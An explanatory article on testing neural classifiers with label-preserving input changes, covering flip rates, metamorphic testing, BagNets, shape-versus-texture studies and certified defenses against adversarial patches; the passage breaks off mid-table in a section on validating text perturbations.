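# Testing accurate neural classifiers with small input changes: invariance tests and perturbation robustness in images and text

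## What an invariance test adds to test accuracy

A neural classifier is a program that uses a neural network to assign an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples that people have labeled with the correct class. Companies and researchers use classifiers for tasks such as naming the object in a photograph or separating complaints from praise in customer reviews. They usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on labeled examples kept out of training. A classifier can do well on that measure and still assign a different class when a photograph shifts by one pixel or a word contains a typing error. To measure how often this happens, testers change the inputs in a defined way and compare the classifier's outputs before and after.

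### Logits, predictions and clean accuracy

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers, such as the red, green and blue intensity of every pixel. From these the network computes one score for each class. Researchers call the raw scores logits, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted class:

f(x) = argmax over c of z(x, c)

Here x is the input, z(x, c) is the logit of class c, and argmax picks the class with the largest logit. Suppose a photograph gets a logit of 4.1 for "toucan", 3.9 for "pelican" and 0.2 for "teapot". A change to the image that raises only the pelican logit by 0.3 switches the prediction from "toucan" to "pelican". If the toucan logit had been 9, the same change would not have affected the prediction.

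Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. If the test examples are independent random draws from a distribution D, clean accuracy estimates the probability that the classifier's output f(x) equals the correct label y for a pair (x, y) drawn from D. With 1,000 test images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. But the estimate applies only to D. Photographs from a different kind of camera come from another distribution, D′, and so do the original photographs after a one-pixel shift. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, define robustness as performance on such a D′.

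Test accuracy can overstate how well a model performs, even on ordinary inputs. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that test sets often contain the same biases as the training data, and that a single overall figure makes it hard to find where a model fails. High accuracy also does not imply that a classifier uses an image as a person would. BagNets, built by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, classify photographs well while ignoring how the parts of the picture fit together.

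### The test and its measures

A perturbation T is a defined change to an input, and T(x) is the changed input. It is label-preserving if the correct answer stays the same: a toucan one pixel further left is still a toucan. A classifier is invariant to T at the input x if

f(T(x)) = f(x)

and sensitive to T at x if the two predictions differ. An invariance test applies a label-preserving perturbation and checks this equality. The logits may move, as long as the same class stays in front.

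Invariance is desirable only when the correct answer stays the same. If someone replaces the toucan with a pelican, a good classifier should change its answer. Wang and colleagues treat tests with label-changing edits as a necessary complement to tests with label-preserving ones.

Shifts are a natural first case because many engineers expected image classifiers to pass. Convolutional networks, long the usual design, apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and training often includes shifted copies of each picture. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that neither of these guarantees invariance, and that small shifts or changes of size can drastically change the prediction.

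Testers mostly report four measures. In the formulas, n is the number of test inputs, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | (1/n) Σ 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ} | Yes |
| Accuracy under T | (1/n) Σ 1{f(T(xᵢ)) = yᵢ} | Yes |
| Flip rate under T | (1/n) Σ 1{f(T(xᵢ)) ≠ f(xᵢ)} | No |
| Robust accuracy over a set S of perturbations | (1/n) Σ 1{f(T(xᵢ)) = yᵢ for every T in S} | Yes |

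Consistency is one minus the flip rate, but papers use different names for these measures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, call the raw share of changed predictions the "flip probability" and use "flip rate" for that share divided by the share for AlexNet, an older network that is their baseline. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, report a "pass rate", which equals consistency when the expected result is an unchanged answer. Wang and colleagues use "robust accuracy" for average accuracy on D′, a much less strict standard than the one in the table.

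### How 190 changed answers become a one-point drop

A classifier might get 800 of 1,000 labeled images right. Suppose a tester then shifts every image by one pixel and runs the classifier again, and it now gets 100 of those 800 images wrong and 90 of the other 200 right.

| | Right after the shift | Wrong after the shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 90 | 110 | 200 |
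| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 79%. This drop is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 1.4 points, so the two accuracies alone give no reason to think that the shift mattered. Yet at least 190 predictions changed, and there may be more, since some of the 110 images that were wrong both times may have moved from one wrong class to another. The flip rate is therefore between 19% and 30%, and only 700 images are right both times.

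For 1,000 images, accuracies of 80% and 79% before and after the change are compatible with as few as 10 changed predictions and as many as 410. Gains and losses cancel in the average, so only comparing the predictions image by image shows how many changed.

Something very similar happens with large language models, which act as classifiers when they answer multiple-choice questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 scored 78.0% without the strings, and its average accuracy with them was the same to a tenth of a point. But its chance of answering an individual question correctly rose or fell by an average of 4.3 percentage points. On the worst-affected tenth of the questions, it fell by 19.7 points. For the newer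 gpt-5.5, accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, but the average change per question reached 4.9 points on one of them.

Language models often sample their answers at random, so they can give different answers to the same question, and a simple count of flips would include this noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, estimated how much change resampling alone would produce, and subtracted that amount. They also found that the affected questions differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' question-by-question changes averaged 0.00, so a list of fragile questions from one model would be of little use for testing another.

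### Average case and worst case

A single shift is a narrow test, so testers will more often want to cover a whole perturbation set S, such as every shift of up to three pixels in any direction. They must then decide how to combine the results.

Average-case testing samples perturbations at random, or in proportion to how often they occur, and averages accuracy over them. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions such as blur and fog this way. Worst-case testing counts an input as correct only if the classifier is right under every perturbation in S. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, uses this stricter rule for robust accuracy.

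Average accuracy over S can be much higher than robust accuracy. Suppose S contains the original image and its eight one-pixel shifts (left, right, up, down and the diagonals), and the classifier fails on exactly one of the nine versions of every image. Its average accuracy over S is 89%, and its robust accuracy is zero. In the example of the 1,000 images, where S contains only the original and the one shift, robust accuracy is 70%. Adding more shifts to S can lower that figure but never raise it.

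The appropriate rule depends on where the changes come from. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter will look for the one change that works, so the filter's operator has to consider the worst case. The changes produced by a camera on a shaking pole aren't chosen to cause errors, so the average is more informative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, consider the probability of a correct answer under random perturbations a more practical measure, because many applications need only keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise proposes training classifiers to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them, since training against the worst case tends to be too conservative.

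The worst case is also much harder to measure than the average. A tester can estimate an average from a random sample of perturbations, but to measure robust accuracy, the tester must rule out every failure in S. S may be infinite, for example when it contains all images within a given distance of the original. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard for such sets even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. In practice, testers search for failures and count the inputs for which they find none. A weak search misses some failures, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

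### Testing without labels

An invariance test doesn't need correct labels because it compares two outputs of the same classifier. Its measure, the flip rate, is the only one in the table of formulas that doesn't include the correct label, y. Computing accuracy requires that label for every input, which usually means paying people to label data. An invariance test can start from any photograph or sentence, including those that arrive after the system is in use.

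The idea comes from software engineering, where testers had long struggled with programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. A procedure that decides whether an output is correct is called a test oracle, and the lack of one is called the oracle problem. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed that testers usually set aside test cases the program has passed, and proposed getting around the oracle problem by deriving new cases from them. One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Asked for 25, it correctly returns position 6, but it has a bug that makes it skip an entry, and looking up the neighbors 18 and 40 exposes the bug. The correct answer for 25 was luck, and a classifier's correct label on a single photograph may also be luck.

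Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, explain the method with the sine function. Few people can say whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12). But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and compare. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the program is faulty, and the tester never needed the true value. The rule that links the two runs is a metamorphic relation. The procedure has three steps:

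1. Find a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs.
2. Choose some source inputs, at random if necessary.
3. Derive a follow-up input from each, run the program on both, and check the relation.

The relation need not be an equality. In another example from Segura and colleagues, a search engine should not report more results for "metamorphic testing" than for "metamorphic" alone. An invariance test is the special case in which the follow-up input changes the source input without changing its correct label, and the two outputs must be equal. Ribeiro and colleagues took the idea from this literature for CheckList, their tool for testing text classifiers. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) had already described studies that applied it to image classifiers and self-driving cars.

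The transfer changes what a failure means. One violated relation proves that a sine program has a bug. Everyone knows that a neural classifier makes mistakes, so a single flip is no news and the rate matters. Even without labels, that rate supports a definite conclusion. If the perturbation preserves the label and each input has one correct class, then at least one of the two answers in every flipped pair is wrong. Hence

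flip rate ≤ (error rate before) + (error rate after)

If the flip rate on unlabeled images is 19%, the two error rates add up to at least 19%, so at least one of them is 9.5% or more. In the worked example, they are 20% and 21%. A tester cannot tell from the flips alone whether the perturbation caused more errors than it corrected.

### The classifier that never flips

A classifier that labels every input "toucan" passes every invariance test with a flip rate of zero, because f(T(x)) and f(x) are both "toucan" for any input x and transformation T. On a test set with 1,000 equally common classes, its accuracy is 0.1%. A low flip rate is therefore uninformative without the accuracy. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because it requires the correct label, but this also means it needs labeled data.

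Real models show milder forms of the problem. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines how language models' answers to multiple-choice questions change when the options are reordered. More accurate models changed their answers less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. The flip rate still can't replace accuracy, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question never flips on it. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about gpt-4.1 in the experiments with made-up words, where it was tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The chance of a correct answer changed by only 1.0 point per question, but the model had answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

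Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how often models passed a test with a wrong answer or failed one with a correct answer. They ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 relations, most of which required the answer to stay the same. Because their data had labels, they could also check whether the model's original answer was right. In about 53% of the tests, the original answer was right and the relation held. In another 27%, the relation held but the original answer was wrong, so about a third of all passes started from an error. In 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, and an accuracy test on the original inputs would have missed all of these failures. In the remaining tenth, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed.

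Those failures also need checking. Cho and colleagues examined 967 by hand and found that 62% were real faults in the model. The rest were false alarms, most often because the perturbation had changed the text too much or too little for the relation to apply.

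## An accurate classifier that ignores arrangement: Brendel and Bethge's BagNets

BagNets classify a photograph by adding up evidence from small patches, regardless of where the patches are in the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019) designed them in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* to make a neural network's decisions easy to trace. Trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, BagNets came fairly close to the accuracy of much more flexible networks. This raised the question of whether ordinary networks also rely on small patches, and whether that is why they fail when an image changes.

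### How a BagNet works

The idea comes from document classification, where a bag-of-words program counts how often each word occurs in a text and ignores the order. Computer vision researchers later applied it to images by sorting small fragments into types, counting each type and training a classifier on the counts. These bag-of-features models reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet before deep networks overtook them. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest logits, while the usual measure, top-1, requires the right class to have the highest logit.

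Brendel and Bethge let a neural network learn the features. They started from ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The part of the image that can affect a value in the network is that value's receptive field. A 3×3 convolution computes each value from one position in the layer below and its eight neighbors, so stacking these convolutions enlarges the receptive field. Two in a row cover a width of five pixels, whereas a 3×3 convolution and a 1×1 convolution together cover only three. At the end of ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 by 483 pixels, according to *DetectorGuard* (2021), which is larger than the 224-by-224 input. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, which shrank the receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. They named the three versions BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33.

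The classification then takes three steps:

1. For each patch, the network computes 2,048 numbers that describe its contents.
2. A linear classifier, which is just a weighted sum for each class, turns these numbers into one logit per class. This is the evidence from that patch.
3. The BagNet averages the evidence over all patches and predicts the class with the highest average.

In symbols, the logit of class c for the image x is

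z(x, c) = (1/P) Σₚ e(xₚ, c)

where P is the number of patches, xₚ stands for the pixels of patch p, and e(xₚ, c) is the evidence for class c in that patch. An ordinary ResNet-50 also ends with an average and a linear classifier, but by then each of the values it averages can depend on most of the image.

A small example shows what the average does. Suppose a photograph has just four patches, with this evidence:

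| Patch | Toucan | Pelican | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Feathers | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Branch | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The prediction is "toucan". If the beak and the leaves trade places, the toucan average is (2 + 3 + 2 + 9)/4, which is still 4, and the other two averages don't change either. The same holds for all 24 ways of placing the four patches. Because the model averages the patch scores, the flip rate is always zero in an invariance test that rearranges the patches.

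Cutting the photograph itself into tiles and shuffling them can change a BagNet's output, because the patches overlap. Every patch that straddled a cut disappears, and new patches appear along the seams. The BagNet is exactly invariant only as long as the collection of patches stays the same. The arrangement of pixels inside a patch can also affect the output, and a patch 33 pixels wide is large enough to contain an eye or the tip of a beak.

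### What small patches are enough for

BagNet-17 reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, about the same as AlexNet, and BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports 92.9% for the unmodified ResNet-50, so the restriction to 33 pixels lowers top-5 accuracy by about five points. The drop is larger in top-1 accuracy. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) lists 41.4%, 55.1% and 61.3% for the three BagNets, against roughly 76% for ResNet-50. Many ImageNet classes are closely related breeds or objects, and small patches seem more useful for narrowing down the candidates than for choosing among them.

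Since the output is a plain average, Brendel and Bethge could map exactly how much evidence each patch supplied. The strongest evidence for the tench, a fish, often came from fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Text was the main evidence for book jackets, so the network labelled a picture of a miniskirt "book jacket" because it contained lettering. It labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith apple" because of the green edge of a sliced cucumber. VGG-16, an older conventional network, also misclassified the miniskirt and cleaver pictures.

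BagNet-33 classifies ImageNet images almost as well when it only counts the patches that favor each class, ignoring the exact strength of their evidence. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every value in its evidence maps with a one or a zero, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold, top-5 accuracy stayed within three to four points of the original for some thresholds.

### Comparing BagNets with ordinary networks

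Brendel and Bethge then looked for signs that ordinary networks work in a similar way. They first scrambled images with a texture synthesis algorithm, which keeps the statistics of a network's hidden activations but not the positions of objects. The results look like wallpaper made from the original photograph. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Brendel and Bethge write that people find such images much harder, though they give no human accuracy. The algorithm doesn't work well for ResNets or DenseNets, so this result covers only VGG-16. The test is also lenient, because the algorithm preserves the kind of internal statistics that a convolutional network computes.

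Their second experiment measured whether distant parts of an image interact. In a BagNet, each part has the same effect whatever the rest of the picture contains. Five loose wheels would supply more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a complete bicycle. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are changes to separate parts of the image, more than one patch width apart, then

z(x) − z(x + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [z(x) − z(x + δᵢ)]

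The left side is the drop in the logit when all the changes happen at once, and the right side is the sum of the drops from each change alone. If hiding the beak lowers the toucan logit by 1.5 and hiding the feet lowers it by 0.5, hiding both lowers it by exactly 2.0. In a network that combines the parts, the logit might drop a little when either part is hidden and a great deal when both are.

To test this, Brendel and Bethge divided each image into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average color, which hides about a quarter of the picture. They did this one square at a time and then all at once, and computed the correlation between the two sides of the equation. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. A high correlation doesn't establish that the two sides are equal,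 because they would also correlate perfectly if one were always double the other.

In a third experiment, Brendel and Bethge used the BagNets' evidence maps to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. They masked the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and recorded the average probability that the network still gave to its original answer. A lower probability means that the masked regions mattered more to the network. For comparison, they also ranked the squares with four established methods that have access to the tested network's internals. DeepLIFT did best of the four.

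| Network under test | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 map | BagNet-17 map | BagNet-33 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

In all but one case, a BagNet's maps located the important regions better than DeepLIFT did, even though the BagNet was not the network being tested. So the networks depend on many of the same image regions. They may still combine those regions differently. A toucan's beak is useful both to a network that counts beaks and to one that checks whether the beak is attached to a head. The three deeper networks also kept much more of their confidence than VGG-16 did.

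Brendel and Bethge drew two conclusions that go beyond these measurements. They suggested that deep networks owe most of their advantage over the old bag-of-features models to better tuning rather than to a different way of deciding. They also suggested that reliance on local features might explain why networks do badly when conditions change, and predicted that a network trained on photographs would inevitably fail on cartoon-like images. But they did not test cartoons, noise, blur or attacks. A BagNet's accuracy shows that small patches are sufficient for most of ImageNet, but not that a ResNet-50, which has access to the whole image, uses only those patches. The second conclusion also requires that the features in those patches be fragile as well as predictive.

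### Texture against shape

Geirhos and colleagues, a group that included Brendel and Bethge, supplied some of the missing tests. They repainted all of ImageNet with an algorithm that gives each photograph the brushwork and colors of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines mostly survive, but the surface patterns no longer say anything about the class. They then measured top-5 accuracy (in percent) for networks trained on either version:

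| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on stylized images | Trained and tested on stylized images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

The middle column matches the prediction for this kind of change. The BagNets' accuracy fell sharply, and so did ResNet-50's, although its receptive field covers the whole image. The last column shows that ResNet-50 can learn to use larger structures if the training images require it, while a BagNet-9 cannot.

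To find out whether an ordinary network relies more on shape or texture, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed them to four networks and ten people, who chose among 16 categories. The shape bias is the percentage of answers matching the shape, out of those matching either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. Training ResNet-50 on the stylized images raised it to 81%. Training on photographs and stylized images together also lowered the error score on Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues attributed such gains to the use of shape, which rain or snow disturbs less than texture.

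Later work undermined that explanation. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that shape bias doesn't predict robustness to corruptions and is mostly a by-product of training on stylized images. Those images improve robustness because they add variety to the training data, whether or not the network relies on shape. If that is right, the link between local features and fragility is weaker than Brendel and Bethge supposed, at least for noise and weather corruptions.

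Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the bias to how training images are prepared rather than to the convolutional architecture itself. Standard training uses random crops that can be as small as 8% of the photograph and often leave out the object's outline. With larger crops, color distortion, blur, noise and longer training, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. Its top-1 accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on hand-drawn sketches but fell from 76.6% to 71.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

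Hermann and colleagues also tested whether a texture-biased network still carries information about shape. They trained simple classifiers on the hidden activations of a ResNet-50, and these identified the shape category of cue-conflict images 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower after the network's final averaging step. That step removes information about position, so part of the shape information may lie in where things are in the image.

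The shape-bias score has problems. In Hermann and colleagues' measurements, the standard ResNet-50 chose the shape category for 11.7% of the conflict images and the texture category for 48.4%. The score ignores the remaining 40% of its answers, which matched neither. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. They also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in such images, and agreement on the textures was poor (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.73 for shapes).

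*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds three objections. The borrowed textures bring colors and pieces of outline with them. They also fill the background, so a network that pools evidence over the whole image gets more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. And the people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape. The last two problems would exaggerate the difference between people and networks.

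### Shuffled photographs

Burgert and colleagues proposed removing one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. To remove shape, they cut each image into a grid of square tiles and shuffled them. A 3×3 grid gives tiles about 75 pixels wide and destroys the overall layout. A 6×6 grid gives tiles of about 37 pixels and also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the changed images as a share of accuracy on the originals:

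| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| CLIP ViT, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% |

In the first column, a standard ResNet-50 keeps most of its accuracy when the overall layout is gone, which is consistent with Brendel and Bethge's findings. The second column fits less well with the idea that networks just count textures, because the network failed on most of the images even though surface patterns like fur survive inside a 37-pixel tile. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. Of all the ImageNet classes, 88% lost more accuracy from the 6×6 shuffle than from smoothing.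 The exceptions included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, which people would also recognize by their surface.

How much of this contradicts a bag-of-features account depends on the size of the features. A patch survives a shuffle only if it lies entirely within one tile. For an image 222 pixels wide, with a patch starting at every pixel, the surviving shares are:

| Patch width | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle |
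|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 86% | 66% |
| 17 pixels | 71% | 37% |
| 33 pixels | 44% | 2% |

If ResNet-50 worked like BagNet-9, the 6×6 shuffle would leave two thirds of its evidence intact, so a fall to 28% would be surprising. If it worked like BagNet-33, almost no patch would survive and the fall would be expected. The experiment is therefore evidence against ResNet-50 relying on a bag of tiny textures, but not against it relying on a bag of object parts. Brendel and Bethge's estimate that VGG-16 has few interactions beyond 30 pixels also points to the larger patch size. The experiment's 12 networks did not include a BagNet, which would have been the obvious control.

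Shuffling the tiles of a 6×6 grid also adds ten straight seams to the image, and convolutional networks respond strongly to edges. Some of the lost accuracy may come from these false edges rather than from the missing shapes. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some modern training methods resemble the test. Cutout, for example, blanks out squares in the training images, which gets the network used to artificial borders. The rise from 28% to 62% may therefore partly reflect familiarity with sharp edges. The rise does rule out the ResNet-50 architecture as the cause of the low figure, since both versions share it.

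The 28% is low partly because Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if its probability exceeded 0.5. The figure rose to 36% when they used the usual rule of taking the most probable category. The 6×6 shuffle was also a stronger treatment than the filter. By their own measures, it removed 82% of the shape information, while the filter removed only about half of the texture. It is therefore risky to conclude from 28% and 80% that shape matters more.

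### Same pieces, different animal

Doshi and colleagues tested networks' use of arrangement without destroying the object. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network scores a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly. A classifier that depended only on the collection of pieces would never score, because it would give both pictures the same answer. With nine categories, random guessing would score about 1% of the time.

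BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 scored 2.8%, 1.4% and 5.5%, so the patches along the seams, which do differ between the two pictures, aren't enough to solve the task. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The best networks reached 78%, and people did slightly better. Accuracy on ImageNet didn't reliably predict accuracy on the pairs. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 76.4% on ImageNet and 23.6% on the pairs, while another trained on images with captions scored 75.0% and 77.8%. The pictures imitate paintings, so networks trained only on photographs may lose some points because the style is unfamiliar.

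Training on stylized images raised the networks' shape bias but had little effect on this score. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar result for shuffled tiles, where a network trained on stylized images lost accuracy at about the same rate as a standard one. A network can therefore classify by shape rather than texture when the two conflict and still make little use of how the parts fit together.

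Across the 86 networks that Doshi and colleagues tested, the score on the pairs had a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to noise, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. This is the best support so far for the suggestion that networks that depend more on local features are more fragile. But it is only a correlation, and the networks with the highest scores had also trained on far more images than the others.

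### Small patches as a defense

Small receptive fields are an advantage against an attacker who can change every pixel within a small square anywhere in the image, as someone could do by putting a sticker on a road sign. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) found that a square covering 3% of the image could make ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's receptive fields are 483 pixels wide, so such a square can influence most of the values that the network averages at the end.

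In a BagNet, a sticker can only affect the patches that overlap it. Along each side of the grid of patches, their number is at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

where p is the width of the sticker, r the width of the receptive field, s the distance between neighboring patches, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. BagNet-17 has 26 × 26 = 676 patches, 8 pixels apart. A sticker with 1% of the image's pixels is about 23 pixels wide, so w = ⌈39/8⌉ = 5, and the attacker controls at most 25 of the 676 patches.

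That alone guarantees nothing, because a single patch can supply unlimited evidence. In the toucan example, a sticker over the leaves that raises their pelican evidence from 2 to 7 lifts the pelican average to 4.25, above the toucan's 4. *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) prevents this by limiting what each patch can contribute. It replaces each patch logit u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. At worst, a patch under the attacker's control then adds 1 to a wrong class and −1 to the right one, so an attacker who controls k patches can overcome a lead of at most 2k. If the correct class leads by more than 50 on the 651 patches the sticker doesn't affect, no sticker in that position can change the answer. An image is certified if it passes this check for every sticker position.

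For each class, PatchGuard finds the window of patches with the most evidence and leaves it out of the sum. This masking removes strong evidence that an attacker produces for a wrong class, and weak evidence rarely changes the result. It has little effect on accuracy for ordinary photographs, since the evidence for the right class usually comes from many places. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, masking windows of 8×8 patches lowered BagNet-17's average accuracy only from 95.9% to 95.7%.

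Xiang and colleagues compared the two defenses on ImageNet, using top-1 accuracy:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% sticker | Certified, 2% sticker | Certified, 3% sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 54–55% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |

These figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy and hold for every possible sticker of that size. For the undefended ResNet-50 with a 3% sticker, the attack gives an upper bound of 0.1%. On ImageNette, PatchGuard certified 89.0% of the images against a 1% sticker. Part of its lead over Clipped BagNet comes from a training procedure designed to increase the number of certified images.

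The defense has about 21 points lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and it protects against only one sticker of limited size. Its proof requires most patches to be unchanged, but fog, noise or a new painting style alters all of them. An undefended BagNet-17 had a top-5 accuracy of 2.5% on Geirhos and colleagues' stylized photographs.

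## Checking that a perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged

BagNet-17's low accuracy on stylized photographs counts against it only if people can still see what the photographs show. In every invariance test, a changed input is valid only if the original label is still correct. Otherwise, the test can count an answer as wrong when the classifier was right to change it. An input is also invalid if nobody can tell what its label should be after the change.

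### The same change can be harmless or harmful

Turning a photograph upside down changes the answer to "what is on top?" but not to "is this a dog?". Mirroring it changes the answer to "what is on the left?". Rotating an image by 180 degrees changes a handwritten 6 into a 9 but doesn't change the correct label for a coin.

A change to a text can affect its meaning without affecting the correct label, or the reverse, so Wang and colleagues treat meaning and label separately. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a film review changes what the text says but not whether the review is favorable. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe the opposite case. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time.

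Replacing words with synonyms is particularly risky in sentiment analysis, where the classifier decides whether a text is positive or negative. One program that Morris and colleagues tested changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which a reader could take as praise. Even a typing error can change the meaning, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out. One wrong letter turns "the film is now showing" into "the film is not showing".

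### The checking procedure

A tester can check a perturbation in four steps:

1. State the task and the change that should not affect the answer, for example: "Replacing one word with a synonym does not change whether a film review is favorable."
2. Choose the strength of the change by having people classify a few inputs at several levels.
3. Have people label a random sample of the changed inputs, mixed with unmodified ones.
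4. Discard the invalid inputs or correct the failure rate for them.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether an image perturbation was too strong for people to classify the images. They laid a colored geometric pattern over photographs from ImageNette at three levels of opacity. Six people classified 25 images at each level and 25 without the pattern, with no time limit, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% throughout. Several networks did much worse even at the lowest opacity. Because people could still classify the images, the pattern is valid for ImageNette's ten very different classes, but it might not be valid for the full ImageNet, where the label can depend on a detail that separates two dog breeds.

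The wording of the question matters in the third step, and the safest choice is to ask people which class the input belongs to, since the classifier has to answer the same question. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Asking whether an input looks altered is also unreliable, because a visible change can leave the class the same, as when fog is added to a photo of a dog. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a study with more than 30,000 crowd ratings, people easily told attacked images from authentic ones. That matters if an attacker needs to avoid notice, but it doesn't show that the correct class changed.

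### Correcting the failure rate

Suppose a tester replaces words in 1,000 film reviews, and the classifier's prediction flips on 150 of them, a flip rate of 15%. People then read the changed reviews and find that 120 have changed from positive to negative or the reverse, including 100 of the 150 on which the prediction flipped.

| | Prediction flips | Prediction stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment unchanged | 50 | 830 | 880 |
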